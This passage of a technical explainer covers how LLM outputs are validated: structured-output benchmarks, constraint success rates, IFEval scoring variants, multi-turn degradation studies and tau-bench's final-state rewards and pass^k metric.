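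Both groups recovered most of the loss by letting the model solve the problem in free text and then fill in the record. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this two-step procedure significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. It needs a second call to the model, but it is an easy precaution when the model is small or the task is hard.

### Valid records with wrong values

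*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how often valid records are also correct. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each resulting record with the expected one. The test has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on document images and 115 based on meetings. The models received only text, including transcripts of the images and meetings, so the scores do not depend on their ability to process images or audio. Extended reasoning was turned off where possible.

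In one worked example, the expected record gives a film director's name, the nationality "American" and the fact that he is no longer alive. The model returns the same record with "United States" as the nationality. The benchmark's seven metrics treat it as follows:

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Whether the record parses and fits the schema | 1 |
| Path recall | Share of the expected fields that are present | 1 |
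| Structure coverage | Agreement between expected and returned fields, counting extra ones | 1 |
| Type safety | Share of returned values that have the right type | 1 |
| Value accuracy | Share of expected values matched exactly | 0.667 |
| Faithfulness | Overlap in words between expected and returned values | 0.667 |
| Perfect response | Whether the whole record matches exactly | 0 |

If a record does not parse or breaks the schema, Singh and colleagues set its value accuracy, faithfulness, path recall and structure coverage to zero. A record with nineteen correct values and one missing required field gets the same value accuracy as an empty reply. This suits a system that would discard the record anyway, but it combines format errors and wrong values in one number. GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest model, has a value accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.4, but only 84.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's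 records fit the schema. Dividing its accuracy by its pass rate gives about 79% for the records that passed, and the same calculation gives about 80% for GPT-5.4. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from format errors, unless GPT-OSS-20B passed mainly on the easier records.

GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, at 99.3%, but only 46.9% of its records were completely correct. The 46.9% excludes the meetings, where hardly any model produced a perfect record. Both figures give more weight to complicated schemas.

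The best value accuracy was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on text from document images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, each from a different model. The meeting transcripts are about eight times as long as the passages, and nearly all of their schemas are complex. The scoring also makes the transcripts look harder than they are, because answers about meetings can often be worded in several ways and exact matching gives no credit for "First of December" when the expected value is "December 1st". Lists must also be in the expected order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the 23.7% value accuracy, scored 46.4% on faithfulness, which measures shared words.

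Other mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, participants gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35". Singh and colleagues show examples of both kinds but do not count them, so the other 76.3% is not a rate of factual errors.

Their company, JigsawStack, sells a competing model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall of the 21. They have released the data and scoring code, so others can check the ranking.

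### Partial credit and very large forms

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) used 995 synthetic workplace messages, such as requests for sick leave, and gave partial credit for values that were nearly right. The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B, scored 0.96 on individual fields, but about half of their records were completely correct.

Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared prompts that contained the schema with the same prompts plus enforcement. Across all models, enforcement cut the number of failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, while mistakes in the values rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise occurred because an output that fails to parse has no values to check. But the number of completely correct records fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, so enforcement mostly turned outputs that a parser would reject into wrong records that it would accept.

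Valid records are harder to get with very large forms. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time on turning 35 PDF documents into records. Only 51% of the attempts gave a valid record, and 4.6% of the fields passed. The 4.6% figure counts every field of an invalid record as a failure. A single 369-field schema for financial reports supplied 84% of all the fields, and no model produced a valid record for it. Within the valid records, 72.9% of the fields passed, though those records probably came from the easier documents.

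Some of the failures had little to do with reading the documents. Of the 103 invalid attempts, 31 had an extra comma before a closing bracket, and 20 failed because of a 100-page limit on PDFs sent to Claude. Constrained decoding should have prevented the extra commas, but when Ferguson and colleagues switched on the providers' own enforcement, the share of valid records fell to 37%. One reason was that all three providers rejected the CV schema. Without enforcement, 62% of attempts with that schema had produced valid records.

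### Checking function calls

Models often use function calls to act through other software. A call consists of a function's name and a value for each of its arguments. A validator first checks the call's structure: the function must exist, the required arguments must be present, and each value must have the right type. It then compares the values with the expected ones. For a meeting, it may need a list of acceptable titles but only one start time. Another method, used by τ-bench, is to execute the call on a copy of the system and compare the final database with the expected one.

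Ray shows why comparing values matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, received 200 requests to book a meeting under each of two conditions, and every call fitted the schema. When the prompt asked for JSON without enforcement, 91.5% of the calls were correct, but with constrained decoding only 48.0% were. All 104 wrong calls with constrained decoding had the wrong duration. One user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model set the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar would accept that call, and so would the schema at the start of this section, because some meetings do last three hours. The drop was measured on one small model and one task, so its size may not apply elsewhere.

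The way a system requests the call can also affect the answer. Fan found that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard mathematics problems in free text but only 10% when it had to submit the answer through a function call. When required to make the call, the model wrote only the arguments and skipped the working. When Fan made the call optional, the model rarely used it and solved 57%.

### Exact and normalised matching

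Before a validator compares two values, it can convert both to a standard form, a step called normalising. Some conversions are always safe, such as sorting the fields in a JSON object, because their order has no meaning. Singh and colleagues do this before they test for a perfect response. Most other conversions suit only some fields.

| Expected | Returned | Exact match | Normalised match | Where the same rule would be wrong |
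|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Ana | Ana, Leo | Fail | Pass, ignoring order | A list of speakers in order |
| Limmat | LIMMAT | Fail | Pass, ignoring case | A password |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 hours | Fail | Pass, converting units | A form that must state minutes |
| 1,500 | 1500 | Fail | Pass, deleting punctuation | 1.5, which would become 15 |

Without normalising, a validator would falsely reject each of the four returned values if the user did not care about the difference. Careless normalising causes false accepts. For example, a validator that drops the units rather than converting them would accept 30 seconds for 30 minutes.

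Ferguson and colleagues handle this by writing a matching rule for each field into the schema itself. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by up to 0.1%, and a language model checks whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. A language model with a separate prompt pairs up list items by content, so their order doesn't matter. Under these rules, "United States" could pass where the expected value is "American".

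Someone still has to choose the right rule for each field. On an expense claim for 560 francs, a tolerance of 0.1% would let through an error of 56 centimes, which an accounts department might not accept. One ExtractBench rule allows for typing errors by passing any text at least 80% similar to the expected text, measured by the number of single-character changes between them. "25 to 35 years" differs from "15 to 35 years" in one character out of 14, so the wrong age range would pass.

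## What happens to a score when every constraint must hold?

Tenckhoff and colleagues found, using workplace messages, that a model can get nearly every field right and still make a mistake in about half of its records. A similar gap between individual and overall accuracy appears whenever a request contains several constraints that the output must meet.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, define a measure for each side of the gap. Suppose there are N instructions, and instruction i contains Cᵢ constraints. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the output meets constraint j of instruction i, and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint success rate is the share of all constraints that the model meets:

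CSR = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢ.

The instruction success rate is the share of instructions for which the model meets every constraint:

ISR = Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ / N,

where Π multiplies the values for one instruction. This is the all-pass rule averaged over the instructions.

Suppose a model meets both constraints in one instruction and seven of the eight in another. The CSR is 90% and the ISR is 50%. The ISR is usually lower, but it can be higher because instructions with more constraints count for more in the CSR. If the model met none of the eight, the CSR would fall to 20% while the ISR stayed at 50%.

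AgentIF has 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The highest share of constraints satisfied (CSR) was 59.8%, from o1-mini, and the highest share of instructions with every constraint satisfied (ISR) was 27.2%, from QwQ-32B. On instructions of more than 6,000 words, every model's ISR was close to zero. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

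### IFEval and its four scores

The practice of reporting both measures comes from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFEval calls each constraint an instruction, so its instruction-level accuracy corresponds to AgentIF's CSR and its prompt-level accuracy to AgentIF's ISR. GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level. The gap is small because the average prompt contains only about 1.5 constraints.

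Each score also has a strict and a loose version. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. If the user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model bolds it, the asterisks that mark the bold text can cause a false reject. Under loose scoring, the program also checks the reply with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. That makes eight versions, counting the original, and a constraint passes if any version meets it. A reply that opens with "Sure, here it is:" before valid JSON therefore fails the strict check and passes the loose one.

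Loose scoring raised GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy to 79.3%, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it can also cause false accepts. For instance, a reply that exceeds the word limit may pass because the program removes its first line. Another weakness of the formula is that different versions of a reply may satisfy different constraints. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 300 words and a fixed closing phrase. The model writes 299 words that end with the phrase, then adds "Hope it helps." on a new line. The full reply is long enough and the version without the last line ends correctly, so both constraints pass, although neither version meets both.

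Published figures are not always labeled with the score they use. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only strict prompt-level accuracy in its main text. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives strict scores at both levels for IFEval and for IFBench, a harder successor with 58 kinds of constraint. The *IFEval* implementation in Inspect Evals averages all four scores. For GPT-4 that average would be 81.3%, which is neither a share of constraints nor a share of prompts. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt-level" to mean the average share of constraints met in each prompt, which gives partial credit.

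### The arithmetic of many checks

Suppose a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model meets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. With twenty constraints, the figure is 35.8%. To meet all ten 95% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

If the constraints are not assumed to be independent, the success rate for ten constraints that are each met 95% of the time can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If the model misses each constraint five times in 100 attempts, there are 50 misses in total. At best, the same five attempts contain all 50 misses, and the other 95 succeed. No more than 95 can succeed, because any one constraint already rules out five. At worst, every miss falls in a different attempt, so 50 attempts fail, which is the most that 50 misses can cause, and the other 50 succeed.

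In general, if the model meets constraint i with probability pᵢ, the same argument gives

max(0, 1 − Σᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all constraints met) ≤ min pᵢ.

The upper limit means that the hardest constraint caps the whole score, however reliably the model meets the others.

When a task has several similar steps, the success rate is often higher than it would be if the steps were independent. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams must cut the right wires with the help of a manual, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If the cuts were independent, the success rate for five would be 0.79⁵, or 31%, but it was 52%. Once a team has worked out how to communicate for the first cut, it can use the same method for the rest.

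The arithmetic also applies to a validator's own mistakes. If a developer adds a check to n existing ones, the new verdict is

Sₙ₊₁(x) = Sₙ(x) AND pₙ₊₁(x).

When every check must pass, adding a check can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse. For a fixed set of artifacts, false accepts can therefore only fall or stay the same, and false rejects can only rise or stay the same. If each of twenty checks wrongly rejects 1% of correct work and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, of it. If the mistakes are not independent, the figure lies between 1% and 20%.

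Adding a check can make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose a validator accepts 60 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, so one in seven accepted outputs is wrong. If a new check rejects 20 of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, one in five accepted outputs is now wrong. Developers should therefore test each new check on outputs known to be correct as well as on faulty ones.

### Adding constraints one at a time

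*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how success falls as constraints are added. Vasileva gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 kinds. A typical request might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters, that includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A separate program checked each constraint, and a reply succeeded only if it passed every check. Vasileva randomized the order of the constraints, and kept settings such as the range of word counts fixed so that longer lists would not contain harder versions of the same constraints.

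With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but all eight in only 5.7% of cases. With twelve, they met 29.2% of the constraints and all twelve in 1.4% of cases. Success falls for two reasons. More constraints have to hold at once, and each one also becomes harder to meet in a longer list. The average rate for a single constraint in a list of k is close to

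72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% all-pass success at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva concludes that the failures are nearly independent. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged only 0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences must spell a word. Almost no pair had a clearly negative correlation, so the study found little sign of constraints that are easier to meet together.

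Multiplying the rates still predicts far too little success. For eight constraints, it predicts 0.407⁸, or 0.08%, but the observed rate was 5.7%. Some of this difference comes from averaging over very unequal models, since GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints in lists of eight and eleven of the others met less than half. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, still too low. The rest suggests that failures cluster in certain replies or requests more than the small average correlation implies.

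Answer extraction is one likely cause. The models had to put their answers between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its replies. When the tags were missing, the validator scored the whole reply, including any reasoning, which could break many constraints at once.

In Vasileva's own comparison, success is also higher than independence predicts, by 26.4 percentage points for one constraint and by about one point for eleven or twelve. The gap for one constraint cannot be evidence about independence, because there is only one success rate and nothing to multiply it by. It probably arises because the prediction uses each constraint's average rate over lists of all lengths, which is lower than its rate when it appears alone. At twelve constraints, the one-point gap makes up most of the 1.4% success rate. Independence explains why success falls so steeply as constraints are added,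 but finding a system's actual rate requires measuring it.

Asking a model to check and revise its reply, or giving it five attempts, let it handle only one or two more constraints before its success rate fell below 50%. Five attempts gave about two-fifths of the improvement that five independent attempts would have given, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes.

Some of the constraints, such as an exact number of characters, are ones that few users would set. In lists of eight or more constraints, models met that one only 4.5% of the time. Because every constraint must hold, no more than 4.5% of the requests that included it could succeed. Checker errors also remained. Vasileva estimates that about 27% of sampled failures on one ordering task were correct answers in a layout that the program could not read.

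More ordinary requests show a milder version of the same problem. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, collected 302 requests from real users, averaging 3.5 constraints each. Only 6.3% of those constraints were of a kind found in IFEval. GPT-4 missed at least one constraint in more than 21% of the requests, as judged by a language model. For code, *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that most advanced models met every constraint less than half the time when there were three or more.

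### Constraints that conflict or do not always apply

If two constraints contradict each other, every output fails under the all-pass rule. Benchmark builders therefore try to remove such requests. Vasileva's program discarded about 32% of random sets of four constraints and about 98% of random sets of twelve because the constraints could not all hold. Vasileva also kept some impossible requests to test the checkers, and no reply to those requests passed.

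Real users contradict themselves, especially in long requests. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting constraints to 100 requests that each already had several constraints. One request asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The stronger models usually gave the right answer when they were asked directly whether a request contained a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, had an F1 score of 87.3%. But when it was given requests with one or two conflicts without being asked about them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out a problem in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases. Models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints.

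When constraints conflict, the most helpful response is to ask the user about it, but neither standard measure rewards this. Suppose a request for an email has twelve constraints, two of which set different lengths. A model that ignores the conflict can still meet eleven, for a CSR of 92%. A model that asks which length to use has not written the email and may meet hardly any. A benchmark with such requests needs a separate check for whether the model reported the conflict, and that check must also penalise needless questions. When prompted to look for conflicts, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the requests with one conflict, but also on 40% of those with none.

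Some constraints apply only under a condition, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*". AgentIF's validator first tests the condition and leaves the constraint out of the score if the condition is false. A validator could instead count such a constraint as met. As long as at least one constraint applies, this choice doesn't affect whether an instruction passes, but it can change the constraint success rate (CSR). If four of ten constraints do not apply and the output meets three of the other six, the CSR is 50% when the four are left out and 70% when they count as met.

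The best success rate on conditional constraints was 41.5%, compared with 59.8% for constraints stated without conditions. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the conditions and tested the models again. In more than 30% of cases the model now succeeded, which suggests that it could do what the constraint required but had misjudged whether the constraint applied.

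About a quarter of AgentIF's instructions also contain constraints that govern other constraints, for example by determining which of several rules the model should follow. A validator that required every listed constraint to hold would then enforce some rules that the user had told the model to disregard. The validator has to work out which constraints apply before it combines the checks.

### All-or-nothing scoring or partial credit?

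All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if a single mistake can ruin the output. A payment form with nine correct fields and a wrong account number sends the money to a stranger, so a score of 90% would be misleading. Partial credit within a single check can mislead in the same way. When Vasileva asked for replies with no repeated words, the replies averaged 78.6% in partial credit, but only 28.4% of them met the requirement.

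The two measures can also rank models differently. In Vasileva's study, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of all constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%, but Gemini met every constraint in 39.4% of requests and Llama in 12.4%. This difference is partly due to Gemini's poor use of the answer tags, which lowered its score on individual constraints.

The main advantage of partial credit is that it gives more information per task, especially on tasks that models rarely complete. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with ten independent constraints each, and a model's rate on single constraints improves from 95% to 96%. Its all-pass rate rises by 6.6 percentage points, from 59.9% to 66.5%, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 4.9 points. Its constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) rises by one point, with a standard error of 0.7. Relative to chance variation, the two gains are about the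 same size. If the single-constraint rate improves from 70% to 71% instead, the all-pass rate rises only from 2.8% to 3.3%, and the gain in CSR is more than twice as large relative to chance variation.

These figures assume that constraints fail independently. If failures cluster within a task, ten constraints in one task provide less evidence than ten separate tasks would. Inspect Evals accounts for this by grouping constraints by prompt when it calculates the standard error of IFEval's instruction-level scores.

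Partial credit also limits the damage from a faulty check. If one of twenty checks rejects everything by mistake, the all-pass rate is zero, while the CSR falls by at most five points. An earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark had a faulty checker, which accepted only one of several valid solutions to 106 of 189 logic puzzles.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by giving important checks more weight, or by making some of them must-pass, so that failing one sets the whole score to zero. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a rule that gives a reply in the wrong language a score of zero, however many of the user's explicit instructions it follows.

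To show the effect of these choices, the table scores six versions of the expense claim from the Zurich trip. The five checks test whether the text parses (p₁), fits the schema (p₂), and has the right total (p₃), currency (p₄) and dates (p₅). The unequal weights are 0.1 each for p₁ and p₂, 0.3 each for p₃ and p₄, and 0.2 for p₅. The last column uses the same weights but makes the first four checks must-pass.

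| Version of the claim | Correct? | Failed check | All-pass | Equal weights | Unequal weights | With must-pass checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first printed | Yes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of 506.00 | No | p₃ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Currency given as euros | No | p₄ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Dates written as 09.03.2026 | Yes | p₅ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hotel stay dated 9 February | No | p₅ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
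| Train ticket with the hotel's name | No | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 33% | | 33% | 87% | 83% | 60% |

Two of the six claims (33%) are correct. The all-pass average is also 33%, but only because one false accept and one false reject cancel out. With equal weights, the average is 87%, even though the accounts department should pay only two of the claims. The must-pass checks lower the average to 60% by scoring any claim with a wrong total or currency as zero.

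None of these rules catches the wrong supplier on the train ticket. The two claims with unusual dates get the same score under every rule, although only one is correct. A developer who sets a pass mark of 0.8 on the weighted score would accept both, and one who requires every check to pass would reject both. To tell them apart, either developer would have to rewrite p₅ so that it can read Swiss dates.

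## At what point in a conversation is success judged?

A model that fills in a form over several turns may produce several versions of it, so the verdict can depend on which version the validator checks. A developer can set the validator to check the first complete answer, the last one or all of them. The validator can also check the results of the conversation instead of the answers, such as calendar entries or database records.

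### One conversation, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting with Leo on Thursday at 10:00. The user doesn't say how long it should last, and the assistant books an hour without asking. The user replies that half an hour is enough, and the assistant shortens the booking. Then the user remembers that Leo is away on Thursday and asks for the same time on Friday, so the assistant moves the meeting. Finally, the user asks for the details to paste into an email. The assistant writes "Friday, 10:00, 60 minutes", although the calendar correctly shows 30.

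| What the validator judges | Request it compares with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Everything the user had said by then | Pass: nobody had mentioned a length |
| First answer | Final request | Fail: wrong day and length |
| Best answer | Final request | Pass, on the third answer |
| Last answer | Final request | Fail: 60 minutes |
| Calendar at the end | Final request | Pass |

When to judge success depends on what people do with the answers. If Leo receives an invitation at every step, an error in the first answer already reaches him. If the user pastes the last answer into an email, Leo gets the wrong length. A check on the final calendar would miss both problems.

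When the user moves the meeting to Friday, the developer has to replace the check for Thursday, because one booking cannot satisfy both. A validator that still used the old request would pass the second answer. If it also ended the conversation at the first pass, the user would never get to mention Friday. A calendar check must also confirm that the Thursday meeting is gone, because an assistant could add the Friday meeting correctly without deleting the old one, which would leave the calendar wrong.

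### The same request in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi measured how much worse models do when a request arrives in pieces. The machine-learning conference ICLR named their study an Outstanding Paper in 2026.

They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, SQL queries, function calls, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. A language model split each instruction into pieces, which they call shards. For example, a problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs becomes an opening question followed by separate facts, such as that he makes 20 an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes. To check that no information was lost, they recombined the shards into one message, once in order and once shuffled. They dropped the instruction if either version scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

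GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the pieces of the request and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it slightly. The validator scores every answer attempt against the complete request. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out, and the best attempt determines the score.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each of three conditions, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. When the pieces of an instruction came as a list in one message, the models scored 95.1% of what they scored on the original instruction, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. When the pieces came over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%.

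That figure is a relative drop, and it varies between tasks. GPT-4.1 fell by about half on SQL queries, from 93.0% to 46.0%, and by about a quarter on Python functions, from 96.6% to 72.6%. Its average drop is 38%, or about 33% without captions and summaries, which have graded scores rather than a pass or fail.

The scoring favours conversations with several turns. A model that receives everything at once gets one attempt, while a model that receives five pieces gets up to five attempts and keeps its best. The second model can pass by guessing luckily, as the assistant would have done if it had assumed half an hour before the user mentioned it. It also cannot spoil a right answer later, because the conversation stops at the first correct attempt. If Laban and Hayashi had continued every conversation to the end and scored only the last attempt, the drop would have been at least as large.

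### Lower best-case scores and greater unreliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They measured aptitude, a model's best case on an instruction, as the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

They explain the difference with an invented example of ten instructions, each run ten times. A model that always solves six instructions and never solves the other four has an average of 60%, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves nine instructions in six or seven of their ten runs and never solves the last can have the same average, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The second model can solve nearly all the instructions, but a user cannot count on it to do so in any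 single conversation.

The two measures are rather coarse for tasks graded pass or fail. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, an instruction that passes in only two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that passes every time. Aptitude can therefore fall only slightly even when the model succeeds much less often.

Early answers seem to cause some of the failures. On the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4% when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because models answer too soon on the problems they understand least.

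In a stronger test, the user told GPT-4o after the last piece that its earlier answers were wrong and restated the whole request as a list in one message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6% on four tasks, up from 59.1% without the restatement, but it scored 90.9% when it got the same list at the start of a conversation. The model had the same information both times, so the earlier turns must have lowered its score. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to models filling gaps with assumptions and then building on their own wrong answers. Consistent with this, correct programs from the longer conversations had 27% more characters than correct programs written in response to one message.

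When 31 instructions were each split into two to eight pieces, both models tested already did much worse with two pieces. Splitting the instructions more finely made little further difference.

### Does the drop persist in newer models?

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and still found a drop of 33%, as reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement over the original test may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes a comparison with the pieces listed in a single message. Measured that way, the original drop would have been roughly 36%. The strongest current models came out after this test and may do better.

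Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, independently reproduced the effect on five older open models, whose scores fell by at least 31%. They then trained each model first to wait or ask for missing details until it had the whole request, and then to match the answers it gave when the same pieces came in one message. On mathematics, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores. No stronger model supplied the final answers, so the models already had the ability but were not using it in conversation.

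*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also rewarded models for not answering while information was missing, and reports that performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

The size of the drop may also depend on the order of the pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) kept them in a fixed order, on the grounds that a user who changes a variable before defining it has set a different kind of task. Laban and Hayashi had avoided some of this problem by making every piece understandable on its own, so their test has no pieces that, like the move to Friday, override an earlier one. Laban expects a steeper drop with users who change their minds.

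### Judging the final state: τ-bench

In τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service, the validator waits until the conversation is over. Each task comes with a list of the actions that a correct agent would take, and the validator carries them out on a fresh copy of the database to obtain the expected result. The reward combines the database check with the search for required information in the agent's replies:

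r = r_database × r_information,

where each factor is 0 or 1.

A reply can easily pass the search for required information by accident. Zhu and colleagues warn that this kind of matching can accept a reply that lists every possible answer, or one that contains the right words after a "not".

Because only the final database counts, an agent can look up the wrong order or ask a pointless question without losing the reward. Mistakes in actions that change the database do far more damage. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that each additional such mistake cuts the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks.

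A company that uses such an agent needs it to work for every customer, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task pass. The fixed target state suits this measure, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, because no grader's opinion can vary between runs. With n runs, of which c pass, the estimate is the share of all selections of k runs that contain only passes:

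pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If 3 of 10 runs pass, 3 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. pass@2, which requires at least one pass in a pair, is 0.533.

The formula is correct on average. If each run passes independently with probability p, all k runs in any given selection pass with probability pᵏ, so the expected share of selections in which every run passes is also pᵏ. Estimating pass^2 by squaring the observed pass rate gives too high a figure on average. With a true rate of 0.3 and ten runs, the square averages 0.111, while the true pass^2 is 0.09.

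In the benchmark's first results, from 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run but had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

### The agent that does nothing

Under the all-pass rule, an output succeeds if no check fails. If there are no checks, nothing can fail, so the output passes. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, for example, `all([])` returns True.

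In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one. If the task also lists no required information, both factors of the reward equal 1 before the conversation begins, and an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues, who were writing a checklist for benchmark builders, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

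The empty agent looks even better on pass^k because it behaves the same way in every run. Its score stays at 38% as k grows, while the score of any agent that varies between runs falls.

SWE-bench avoids this fault because every task has at least one test that fails until someone fixes the bug. A task that calls for a refusal cannot have such a test on the database, since the database should not change. The check has to cover the agent's replies instead, for example by requiring it to tell the customer that the ticket cannot be changed.

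### Corrections to τ-bench and its successors

Many of the original tasks also had wrong answer keys. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain counts 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty. Some keys had the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the policy forbids, and some tasks asked for changes to dates that had already passed. Small differences between early airline scores are thus weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Princeton now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results, and the best agent listed scores 83.1% on them.

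The benchmark's developers have since released two successors. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. For τ³-bench, the developers at Sierra corrected expected actions and ambiguous wording in the older tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic and others. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation from October, still repaired 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks, but none of the 114 telecom tasks. Its airline count is much lower than Princeton's, perhaps because *J-tau* started from a later release or used narrower criteria.

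Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists τ²-bench as saturated. The banking domain added with τ³-bench was much harder when it appeared, because agents must find the right rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, then the best model, completed about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it was given the relevant documents.

Some of those banking tasks turned out to be impossible. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,572 failed runs with the expected actions. In some tasks the expected result depended on a detail that neither the policy nor the customer's instructions settled, and in others it contradicted them. No correct agent could pass these tasks, so the early banking scores were probably somewhat too low. Such faults are also common in new tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of its 580 tasks before release found 101 that needed correction.

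### Errors by simulated users and extractors

A simulated user can make mistakes, such as omitting a requirement or revealing only part of it, and the validator then counts these against the model. Laban and Hayashi inspected simulated conversations by hand and found that the user revealed exactly one piece, in full, in 96.0% of its turns.

A simulated user adds variation even when it makes no mistakes. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini played the user in 15 conversations and worded the same clue 11 different ways. A single-message test has no simulated user, so some of the extra unreliability that Laban and Hayashi measured could come from the simulated user.

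Their temperature experiment helps to separate the two. They set the temperature of the tested model to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its replies, and then varied the simulated user's temperature:

| Unreliability with the tested model at temperature 0 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Several turns, user at temperature 0 | 30.5 | 29.7 |
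| Several turns, user at temperature 1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |

Variation in the user's wording accounted for nearly half of the increase for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly any of it for GPT-4o. Even at temperature zero, tiny differences in an early reply can change the course of a conversation.

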